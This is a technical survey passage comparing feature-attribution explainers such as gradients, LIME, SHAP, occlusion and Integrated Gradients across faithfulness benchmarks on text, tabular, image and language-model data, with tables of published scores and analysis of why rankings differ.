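| Explainer | Top words deleted (lower is better) | Top words replaced by likely words (lower is better) | Least important words padded (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.526** | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.588 | **0.617** | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.638 | 0.702 | **0.984** |

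Each explainer wins on the test that most resembles its own method. The first two columns are easier to compare because they differ only in how the top words are altered. The third test also switches to altering the least important words, which makes it closer to a sufficiency test, so HEDGE's win may be due as much to that switch as to the padding. All three explainers work by altering the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the test could also make a gradient method win.

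A deletion test measures what the classifier does when words are removed, and an explainer that predicts this well is faithful in that respect. Ju and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that nobody should use these tests to compare explainers. The mistake is to report the result as faithfulness in general. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should decide the metric. If so, a test that resembles an explainer is acceptable when there is an independent reason to care about the kind of change the test makes to the input.

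### Forty ways to remove part of a picture

Researchers can also measure how much the removal method matters. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran 40 versions of a deletion test on 100 ImageNet photographs. They combined four superpixel sizes, two networks and five ways to fill the gaps: the average colour, a colour sampled from the same picture, a piece of another training photograph, a simple extension of the surrounding pixels, and new content generated by a diffusion model.

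They ranked gradient-based explainers, LRP and a random order. Removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings across the 40 versions, and removing the least important first produced 23. Three of the explainers are enough to show the problem:

| Gaps filled with | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of other photographs | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
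| Diffusion model | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients can rank first or last depending on what replaces the removed features and whether the most or least important features are removed first. Blücher and colleagues write that an adversary could promote any method by choosing the right version of the test.

Much of the disagreement comes from how fast the network's confidence falls when superpixels are removed at random. If it falls almost immediately, even a perfect ranking can't make it fall much faster, so removing the most important superpixels first hardly separates good explainers from bad ones. If it stays high, removing the least important ones first has the same problem. The filling that replaced the removed superpixels had the largest effect on this speed, but the network's training also mattered. Two networks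 with the same architecture responded very differently to patches of constant colour, because one had learned to ignore such patches after training on heavily altered pictures.

Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

symmetric relevance gain = area with the least important first − area with the most important first.

Under this measure, a random order scores zero on average, no matter how fast the confidence falls. Using the measure reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between methods that were adjacent or low in the rankings.

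They then used it to compare explainers on one network with 25 superpixels per picture, filling gaps from the surrounding pixels:

| Explainer | Symmetric relevance gain (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filling as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Occlusion, same filling as the test | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.25 |
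| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

The Shapley values gain 0.07 points when their filling matches the test's, but they lead even without the match. Blücher and colleagues call this reassuring, and it is the best evidence here against the view that a removal test only measures resemblance. The evidence is weaker because the Shapley values score whole superpixels, the same units that the test removes, whereas the gradient methods score single pixels and then average them. Also, when the test filled gaps with the diffusion model and removed parts only in most-important-first order, the Shapley values scored 0.20 to 0.22, which still beat the plain gradient's 0.15 but no longer led LRP's 0.21.

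Other image studies show more ways a ranking can change. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at the start of a deletion test, but the fall then stalled, so its rank against occlusion and LRP can depend on where the test stops. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each superpixel with its own average colour hides much less from a classifier than filling them all with a single colour, especially when the superpixels are small, so an explainer that uses average colours may remove almost no information.

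### The puzzle of the text result

In Atanasova and colleagues' 2020 masking test, the plain gradient did better than LIME and occlusion. Going by Han and colleagues' experiment, it should have done worse, because masking a word is an on/off change. There are four obvious explanations for the mismatch.

One possible explanation for the surrogates' low scores is that they had too few samples. This probably hurt LIME on some texts, but it can't explain occlusion's result. Occlusion involves no sampling, yet it did barely better than random order on e-SNLI with BERT.

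A mismatch between how the explainers and the test removed words may also have lowered occlusion's score, but the other studies don't suggest that this alone would reduce it to the level of chance. Atanasova and colleagues' occlusion replaced a token with the value zero, which is the number of the padding token in BERT's standard vocabulary, while the test used the mask token. Mismatches of this kind had fairly small effects in the other studies, though those used different data and models. When Ju and colleagues switched from deleting words to replacing them, leave-one-out fell only from first place to second, and using the wrong filling lowered the score of Blücher and colleagues' Shapley values by about 15%.

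The test also removes many words at once. An e-SNLI example has about 27 tokens, so even the first step masks about three of them, and half of the later steps mask more than half the text. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it can miss words that carry the same evidence, whereas Shapley value sampling considers removals of every size. If this were the main problem, Shapley value sampling should have clearly beaten occlusion, but both score 55.6 on average over the nine combinations of network and dataset. The plain gradient describes even smaller changes than occlusion does, yet it did far better than either.

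That leaves the unsigned scores. Gradient times input is the most useful comparison, because the study ran it both ways. The averages over the nine combinations are:

| Explainer | Average masking score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm (unsigned) | 39.1 |
| LIME | 53.5 |
| Gradient times input, average (signed) | 54.7 |
| Occlusion | 55.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 55.6 |

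Signed gradient times input behaves like LIME and occlusion, so the study doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' framework, which groups them together. The large gap is between two ways of aggregating the same gradient-input products, only one of which keeps their signs. Most of the apparent advantage of gradients disappears when we compare only signed scores.

The published scores for random order average 53.9, so all four signed methods did about as well as chance on a test that should have suited them, and it is unclear why. Signed scores don't always lead to poor results. In Blücher and colleagues' test, signed Shapley values still came first after taking absolute values raised gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, probably because positive and negative pixels no longer cancelled within a superpixel. Occlusion can also work well on BERT. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, deleting up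 to a fifth of the words in the order given by leave-one-out lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.54 on average.

The most likely explanation is therefore something particular to the 2020 test, such as the possible mix-up over the class or sorting direction described earlier, but this is an inference from published averages.

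## How the ranking changes on tabular data and images

Tabular data usually have far fewer features than a text or a photograph, so a surrogate needs fewer queries and gradients lose some of their advantage. Published rankings on such data still differ, largely because the studies alter the columns in different ways.

### Small noise on every column

Agarwal and colleagues used OpenXAI to compare six explainers on eight tabular datasets, with one logistic regression and one neural network for each dataset. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 units. One of their measures, PGI, adds noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the predicted probability moves. The features run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it typically changes a feature by about a tenth of its range.

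These are the PGI scores for the neural networks in the latest version of the paper (higher is better):

| Dataset | Random order | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.053 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Adult income | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
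| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Loan default | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| Diabetes | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Heart disease | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| German credit | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.063 |

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are practically tied on every dataset. Their lead over SHAP is at least 2.6 times the combined standard error on six of the eight datasets and about twice that error on the diabetes data. These standard errors measure variation between test inputs for a single trained network, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining.

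The theory predicts the tie between LIME and two gradient methods. LIME sampled with noise of the same width as SmoothGrad and PGI, which makes it close to C-LIME, a method that estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad. Noise this small mostly measures sensitivity, while SHAP and gradient times input estimate contributions. On the income data, these two methods did about as well as a random ordering of the features.

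The logistic regressions show the same split. On the reoffending data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME each score 0.058, SHAP and gradient times input each score 0.033, and a random order scores 0.029.

Integrated Gradients, which the table leaves out, averages 0.102 over the eight networks, close to the plain gradient's 0.105. On the logistic regressions, it ranked the features exactly as the weights do, while gradient times input did not. With the standard formula and a baseline of zero, the two methods would be identical in a linear model, so Agarwal and colleagues must have left out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Without that step, Integrated Gradients is an average gradient, so the standard formula may give a different PGI score.

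The order reverses on the German credit data, but the evidence for this is weak. Gradient times input leads the plain gradient by 0.009, about 1.6 times the combined standard error, and the network classifies only 61.5% of the test cases correctly.

### Two versions of the same benchmark

An earlier version of the OpenXAI paper gives very different results. These are its PGI scores for the network trained on the income data, next to the latest ones:

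| Explainer | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.069 |
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.233 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.071 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.230 |

In the earlier version, the plain gradient did worse than chance, and SHAP clearly beat it. Only SmoothGrad and LIME did well in both versions. The earlier scores are also several times larger, so the noise size or the way of combining results probably changed too.

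The fault was probably in the handling of signs, which was also the main suspect in the 2020 text study. The evidence comes from the earlier logistic regressions. In a logistic regression, averaging the gradient over noisy inputs only rescales it, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad must rank the features by size identically. On the income data, the earlier paper reports a perfect rank correlation with the weights for both methods, but PGI scores of 0.297 and 0.485, respectively. Their sign agreement with the weights also differed, at 0.138 and 0.741. In the latest version, both methods have perfect sign agreement on the reoffending data, and their PGI scores are equal.

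### Setting columns to zero

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, replaced features with zero instead of adding noise, and a different method ranked first. Their most detailed results are for the Diamonds dataset, where a model predicts a number from nine features. They trained two models, a neural network with three layers of 128 units and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

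Faithfulness correlation, one of their metrics, sets random groups of features to zero and correlates the change in the prediction with the sum of the attributions in each group. By default a group contains 20% of the features, or about two of the nine. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top 30%. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds:

| Explainer | Correlation, network | Comprehensiveness, network | Sufficiency, network (lower is better) | Correlation, XGBoost |
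|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.884 ± 0.017 | 0.110 ± 0.004 | 0.068 ± 0.003 | 0.911 ± 0.031 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 ± 0.029 | 0.105 ± 0.005 | 0.068 ± 0.003 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 ± 0.033 | 0.103 ± 0.004 | 0.074 ± 0.003 | 0.870 ± 0.024 |
| LIME | 0.728 ± 0.022 | 0.101 ± 0.005 | 0.078 ± 0.003 | 0.837 ± 0.027 |
| Plain gradient | 0.302 ± 0.034 | 0.077 ± 0.006 | 0.110 ± 0.008 | – |

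For the network, the plain gradient ranks last on all three measures, by far more than the variation between seeds. Shapley value sampling leads Integrated Gradients on correlation by more than either method's standard deviation. Its lead on comprehensiveness is no more than one standard deviation, and the two methods tie on sufficiency. On a version of the deletion test, Integrated Gradients is slightly ahead, at 0.200 against 0.204 for Shapley value sampling, but this difference is also within the spread.

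The full set of about 50 datasets gives stronger evidence for Shapley value sampling. For networks, on each of these four metrics, it ranked first on at least 59% of the datasets, and no other explainer ranked first on more than 12%. However, these rankings don't show how large the leads were, and on Diamonds several were tiny.

The plain gradient did best on infidelity, ranking first in 45% of cases for networks. Sithakoul and colleagues computed infidelity with Gaussian noise, so this result broadly matches the split between noise and zeroing that Han and colleagues' framework predicts. The Diamonds scores hardly support it, however, because they range only from 0.098 for the plain gradient to 0.107 for DeepLIFT, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004. These scores may be so close partly because Sithakoul and colleagues took absolute values of all attributions for regression tasks,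 while infidelity measures how well attributions predict changes in either direction.

Using absolute values does have an advantage, because no explainer in this comparison gained or lost by keeping its signs. Sithakoul and colleagues chose absolute values after comparing them with signed ones. When they removed features from the highest raw Shapley value down, the prediction changed at the start and again at the end, when they removed the strongly negative features. With absolute values, the large changes came first.

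### Tree ensembles

The XGBoost column has gaps because a decision tree has no useful gradient. Suppose a tree gives an applicant a score of 0.3 if their income is below $40,000 and 0.7 otherwise. At $38,000 the slope is zero, although $2,000 more would raise the score by 0.4. Adding hundreds of trees creates more steps, but the slope between them is still zero. XGBoost is a gradient boosting method, but the "gradient" in that name refers to how training reduces the model's errors and doesn't provide slopes for the features.

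A surrogate can still find a slope if its noise is wide enough to reach the step. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the expected C-LIME coefficient for this tree is

a = 0.4 × φ(2,000/σ) / σ,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If σ is $5,000, the coefficient is about 0.029 per $1,000 of income. If σ is $500, the noise almost never crosses the threshold and the coefficient is about 0.0001. The right width depends on what change in income the user has in mind, because the tree itself has no natural scale for a "small" change.

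TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values directly from the branches of each tree, which is faster than sampling. When a feature is absent, the common version of TreeSHAP follows both branches at any split on that feature and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the depth of the trees instead of doubling with each extra feature. Sithakoul and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as a combination of perturbation and gradient methods, but it uses no gradients. They didn't include it in their results.

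Among the explainers they did run on XGBoost, the choice often made little difference. Comprehensiveness was 0.199 for Shapley value sampling, 0.197 for LIME and 0.195 for KernelSHAP, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Shapley value sampling and LIME differed by more than the variation between seeds on two faithfulness metrics, faithfulness correlation and monotonicity. Monotonicity checks whether the sizes of the changes in the prediction follow the order that the attributions imply. Shapley value sampling scored 0.900 ± 0.050 on it, and LIME scored 0.675 ± 0.061.

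### Categories without slopes

Gradients are hard to interpret for categorical columns even in a smooth network. The usual approach, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. Suppose a linear score has these weights for marital status, and the applicant is single:

| Column | Value | Weight | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
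| Single | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Married | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Divorced | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The plain gradient ranks "married" first, although the applicant isn't married. Gradient times input gives zero to every category that doesn't apply. Getting married would switch one column off and another on, raising the score by 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and neither method gives this number.

The model's scores for real applicants also don't determine these weights. If we add 5 to all three and subtract 5 from the intercept, every applicant gets the same score, because exactly one of the columns is always 1. But the weights become 5.2, 6.5 and 4.6, and the attribution for "single" rises from 0.2 to 5.2. Setting "single" to zero has the same problem, since it creates an applicant with no marital status. Only the differences between categories stay fixed, so an explainer should treat the columns as one feature and swap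 in a real category.

Tests that add noise can also create unrealistic inputs. The German credit data use one-hot columns, where every value is 0 or 1, and PGI could turn a 1 into 0.93, a value that no applicant has. These columns may help explain why the ranking of explainers differs on this dataset, but nobody has isolated that cause.

### Networks with known behaviours

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks that each do one known thing, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. They derived correct attributions by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, and compared them with the explainers' output. They also trained ordinary networks on the same artificial data. The table gives the mean squared error, with the standard deviation over five trials:

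| Explainer | Conflict, built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, built | Interaction, trained | AND rule, built | AND rule, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.060 ± 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.084 ± 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.044 ± 0.035 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.108 ± 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.124 ± 0.113 | 0.094 ± 0.002 | 0.066 ± 0.002 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 ± 0.013 | 0.068 ± 0.022 | 0.073 ± 0.067 | 0.074 ± 0.067 | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.045 ± 0.033 |
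| KernelSHAP | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.574 ± 0.113 | 0.128 ± 0.108 | 0.131 ± 0.105 | 0.355 ± 0.008 | 0.187 ± 0.157 |
| LIME, plain regression | 0.179 ± 0.040 | 0.253 ± 0.059 | 0.099 ± 0.082 | 0.104 ± 0.084 | 0.064 ± 0.001 | 0.072 ± 0.008 |

Every explainer in the table also passed a simpler test on a built network that computes a weighted sum.

In the conflict test, one feature cancels another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature would suggest a low risk, but who has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Suppose the temperature alone would lower the risk by 2 points and the drug fully cancels this. The test's correct attributions are then −2 for the temperature and +2 for the drug. In the built network, the cancellation pushes the hidden units onto the flat part of the ReLU, so the gradients for both features are zero. Shapley values average over the two orders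 of adding the features, which gives −1 and +1. The Shapley errors are therefore half as large as the gradient errors, and the squared errors a quarter as large. A quarter of the gradient methods' 0.175 is 0.044, close to the actual result of 0.055 for Shapley value sampling.

In the interaction test, a category changes how much a number counts. For example, a client's salary might be multiplied by one if the client is young and by three if the client is old. For an old client with a salary of 1 unit, the test assigns all 3 points to salary and none to age, because it removes salary first, and age then has no effect on the score. Shapley values give 2 points to salary and 1 to age. It is questionable to count that split as an error, since age does affect the score when salary is present. The gradient methods' perfect result on the built network therefore depends partly on the order in which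 Lee and colleagues removed the features.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and KernelSHAP to their linear surrogates, which fit non-linear networks badly. This can't explain KernelSHAP's results, because with enough masks its regression returns the same Shapley values that Shapley value sampling estimates. KernelSHAP's error of 0.470, against 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, must come mainly from estimation, most likely from using too few masks for the 20 features in the conflict test.

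On the trained networks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling score within one standard deviation of each other in all three tests. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads a conflict over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The large differences on the built networks show how each method can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

Another test, for features where zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, seems not to measure what it should. Lee and colleagues write that a good explainer should give such a feature a nonzero score, but their formula calculates the "correct" score by setting the feature to a baseline of zero and recording the change. If the feature is already zero, nothing changes, so the "correct" score is zero. Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling all had no error on the built network, but that doesn't show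 that they can give a meaningful zero a nonzero score.

In another test, a software fault made DeepLIFT look inaccurate. It had an average error of 62.9 on a network where most other explainers had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum's implementation, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the logits. When they corrected it, the error fell to zero.

### Seventeen explainers on images

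In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explainers and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. For images, they used ImageNet photographs, retina scans and aerial pictures, with two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0) and one vision transformer (DeiT). They also tested the explainers on three-dimensional medical scans and on point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space.

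They ranked the explainers separately on each metric. The table gives median faithfulness ranks, where 1 is best:

| Explainer | Images (of 17) | Medical scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 7 |
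| LIME | 16 | 9 | 6 |

On images, the plain gradient beat LIME on nine of the 11 metrics. If the metrics were independent, a lead this large for either explainer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Many of them are variants of the same removal test, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. On the other two kinds of data, LIME was slightly ahead. The medical-scan ranks deserve some caution because three of the metrics produced identical rankings of all 17 explainers, so they hardly count as separate tests.

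Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice. It averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, so the user doesn't have to pick one, and it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. DeepLIFT SHAP, which also averages over several baselines, had the best median rank on images of any explainer in the table. The best results on images therefore came from methods that use a backward pass, but not from the plain gradient. Adding SmoothGrad's noise didn't substantially improve faithfulness.

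Occlusion ranked higher than the plain gradient on six metrics and lower on five. When the test removed pixels, the plain gradient came 9th and occlusion 16th, but when it removed whole regions, occlusion came 3rd and the plain gradient 14th. Occlusion itself covers regions, so the explainer that resembles the test again ranked higher.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes methods that edit the input as closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients. These results only partly support that view. Occlusion scored about the same as the plain gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP scored lower, and several gradient methods with baselines scored higher than all three input-editing methods. Blücher and colleagues' Shapley values are better evidence for the paper's view, since they ranked first even when removed parts of the input were filled in differently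 than in the test.

Klein and colleagues also checked how far the metrics agree on each method's rank. For KernelSHAP, the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks in a large majority of cases, so its poor result on images is fairly secure. For occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, this was true in only about 27% of cases, and occlusion's middle rank combines ranks from 2 to 16. Because the metrics can disagree this much, Klein and colleagues object to averaging normalised scores over a few of them. They cite M4, a 2023 benchmark that covers several kinds of data and model, as an example of this practice.

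### The cost of superpixels

LIME probably ranks low on images because it scores whole superpixels. If a 224 by 224 pixel image is divided into 50 superpixels, each contains about 1,000 pixels. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak, which fills 100 pixels of one superpixel. LIME may correctly rank that superpixel first, but all of its 1,000 pixels get the same score. If a test removes 100 of those pixels in random order, only about ten will belong to the beak. With an explainer that scores each pixel separately, the test could remove the whole beak in the same number of steps.

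The handicap disappears when the test removes whole superpixels. This probably explains much of why KernelSHAP came near the bottom in LATEC while Shapley values came first in Blücher and colleagues' test. One of the two LATEC metrics on which LIME beat the plain gradient also removes superpixels. The other, ROAD, removes pixels, so the size of the removed units can't be the whole explanation.

The boundaries of the image regions matter as well as their size. Klein and colleagues found that the performance of LIME and KernelSHAP depended strongly on how well the superpixels or grid suited the image, and that adjusting them for individual images took a lot of time. They chose the explainers' settings for each dataset by looking at the maps, which favours settings that make the maps plausible rather than faithful. They advise against both surrogates for high-dimensional data, but their evidence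 better supports a narrower conclusion, that LIME with fixed superpixels is a poor choice when the user needs to know which pixels mattered.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In LATEC, the rankings of explainers mostly stayed similar across architectures, even though convolutional networks and vision transformers process images differently. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and larger areas later. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer.

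Grad-CAM and its relatives were one exception. They changed rank more than most methods, possibly because the last layers of the two kinds of network represent an image differently. LRP was the other exception, especially on the three-dimensional data. Its usual rules for passing relevance backward don't preserve total relevance in a transformer, so Klein and colleagues had to use another rule there. For transformers, they prefer a variant that combines relevance with attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. This variant's median faithfulness rank on images was 6, but it came first on three metrics and last on another, so the case for it depends heavily on the choice of metric.

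Lee and colleagues compared the two architectures on artificial pictures of shapes and dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. They trained each network five times and measured the share of the attribution that fell on the foreground object. In the balanced data, every object appeared equally often with every background, so the background held no clue to the answer:

| Explainer | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
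|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 ± 0.048 | 0.708 ± 0.024 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 ± 0.041 | 0.708 ± 0.024 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 ± 0.046 | 0.675 ± 0.019 |

The difference between architectures is much larger than the variation between training runs, while the three explainers are nearly tied. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to distant patches. If it does use the background, a lower share is faithful to the model. Average accuracy was 86% for the convolutional network and 82% for the transformer, so neither can have relied on the object correctly every time. When Lee and colleagues paired certain objects more often with certain backgrounds, the convolutional network's share fell to about 0.5, as it should if the network had learned to use the background. They did not run any surrogate or removal-based explainers on these images, so it is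 unknown whether LIME or occlusion would have detected the same change.

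## Text classifiers since 2020 and large language models

In the 2020 study, the plain gradient beat LIME with BERT on every dataset. In later benchmarks on BERT and similar classifiers, LIME and SHAP mostly scored higher, at least in tests that remove words.

### Benchmarks with the same classifiers and explainers

ferret is a Python library that runs gradient methods, LIME and SHAP on one classifier and scores the results. Its version of SHAP, Partition SHAP, saves queries by removing groups of words together. To demonstrate the library, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, explained why a classifier gave the sarcastic sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" a probability of 0.92 for "positive". The last column gives the rank correlation with leave-one-out (occlusion) scores.

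| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Plain gradient | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| Gradient times input | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The signs of the scores explain much of this table, in which SHAP appears to be the clear winner. ferret drops words with negative scores before it computes the first two metrics. Integrated Gradients × input gave all seven tokens negative scores, so none were left to remove, although its ranking agreed best with leave-one-out. Reversing the signs of gradient × input would turn its −0.81 into 0.81, the highest value in the column. On ten examples of hate speech, SHAP agreed best with leave-one-out, while SHAP and the plain gradient did best on the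 other two metrics.

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) used ferret on a larger scale. They trained BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, on film-review sentences, news topics and hateful tweets. The table shows their scores averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. The last column is from a different kind of test, described below.

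| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with leave-one-out | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| SHAP | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.53 |

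LIME and SHAP took the top two places on comprehensiveness in all six combinations, the clearest reversal of the 2020 ranking on similar models. The test favors them because both explainers learn from removing words, and the metrics remove words too. The plain gradient in ferret also seems to be unsigned, since its scores in the one-sentence example are all positive. It could therefore rank a word that opposes the prediction first. Reversed signs can't explain why gradient times input did poorly, because its correlation with leave-one-out is close to zero. The tweet classifiers were right only 52% and 54% of the time, but leaving them out would widen the lead of LIME and SHAP over the gradient methods.

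The ranking can change again with other metrics. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight explainers on the full set of film reviews that the 2020 study drew on. DeepLIFT, which uses a modified backward pass, had the best overall faithfulness scores, particularly on metrics that mask words at random in proportion to their attributions. SHAP came first only on plausibility.

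Training can also affect faithfulness scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) trained a legal classifier with a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The classifier's accuracy didn't change, but SHAP's sufficiency got worse with all five random seeds. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

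### Explaining detectors of machine-written text

People know which words should matter for sentiment, so it is an easier subject for explanations than the detection of machine-generated text, which Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) studied in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They explained three detectors' verdicts on 305 documents with SHAP, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that are enough to keep the prediction the same. They tested no gradient methods, so their results can't be used to rank gradient-based and surrogate-model explainers, but they show how a removal test can fail.

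One test used documents that mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT. An explainer scored a hit if its top word came from the kind of author that the detector predicted. SHAP scored 0.692, Anchors 0.589 and LIME 0.546, against 0.565 for random scores. Another test removed ten words from documents that the detectors had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 50.4 points with SHAP's top words, 46.9 with LIME's and 51.2 with random words. The gaps themselves may change a detector's prediction, whichever words are missing, so this result is weak evidence about SHAP or LIME.

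Thirty-six people with a computing background also tried to predict the detectors' verdicts before and after seeing explanations. They rated LIME's explanations the most useful, yet their accuracy fell from 74% to 64% after seeing them. With SHAP's explanations, accuracy went from 76% to 78%, a change that could be due to chance.

### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett's own test avoids removing words. They search for small edits that change the classifier's prediction, such as near-synonyms, misspellings, or different names and numbers. If the prediction changes, they argue, the reasons for it must have changed, so a faithful explainer should give different attributions before and after the edit. Their measure is

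adversarial sensitivity = average of (1 − τ)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different words. A value of 0 means that the two rankings are identical, 0.5 that they are unrelated, and 1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Manna and Sett found that LIME, SHAP and the two methods that multiply by the input had the highest scores, all close together, while the plain gradient scored far lower. They present the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. It may not even be necessary, because purely random attributions would score about 0.5, three times the plain gradient's score.

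Signed scores also do better on this test than unsigned ones. The earlier invented classifier adds 2 points for "great", 2 for "funny" and −3 for "dull", and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In a review with all three words, replacing "funny" with "amusing", worth 0.5, lowers the total from 1 to −0.5 and flips the prediction. Signed scores for the class "positive" rank "great" first and "dull" last. Signed scores for "negative" reverse that order, although the classifier still gives both words the same points. Unsigned scores rank "dull" first for both classes, so they look insensitive.

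The published numbers fit this account. Changing a name or a number alters very little of the text, and on film-review sentences with BERT, this attack gave LIME a sensitivity of 0.86 and the plain gradient only 0.04. The attack rarely succeeded on those sentences, so both figures are based on few examples. The news data have four classes, so evidence against one class isn't automatically evidence for another. On those data, LIME's average falls from 0.78 to 0.65, and the plain gradient's rises from 0.14 to 0.21. The gradient may therefore rank last largely because its scores lack signs.

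### What changes with a large language model

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. There is no single class to explain. The usual substitute is the probability that the model gives to its whole answer Y, or to one sentence of it:

log p(Y | prompt) = log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + …

The answer stays fixed while the explainer changes the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the leave-one-out score for a unit such as a sentence or a document:

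aᵢ = log p(Y | prompt) − log p(Y | prompt without unit i).

A score of 2.3 means that the answer becomes ten times less likely without the unit.

The same paper uses these scores to decide whether an answer came from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. If no unit has a positive score, the answer is attributed to training. This can go wrong when two documents state the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other. Both then score zero, as both features did in the saturation example.

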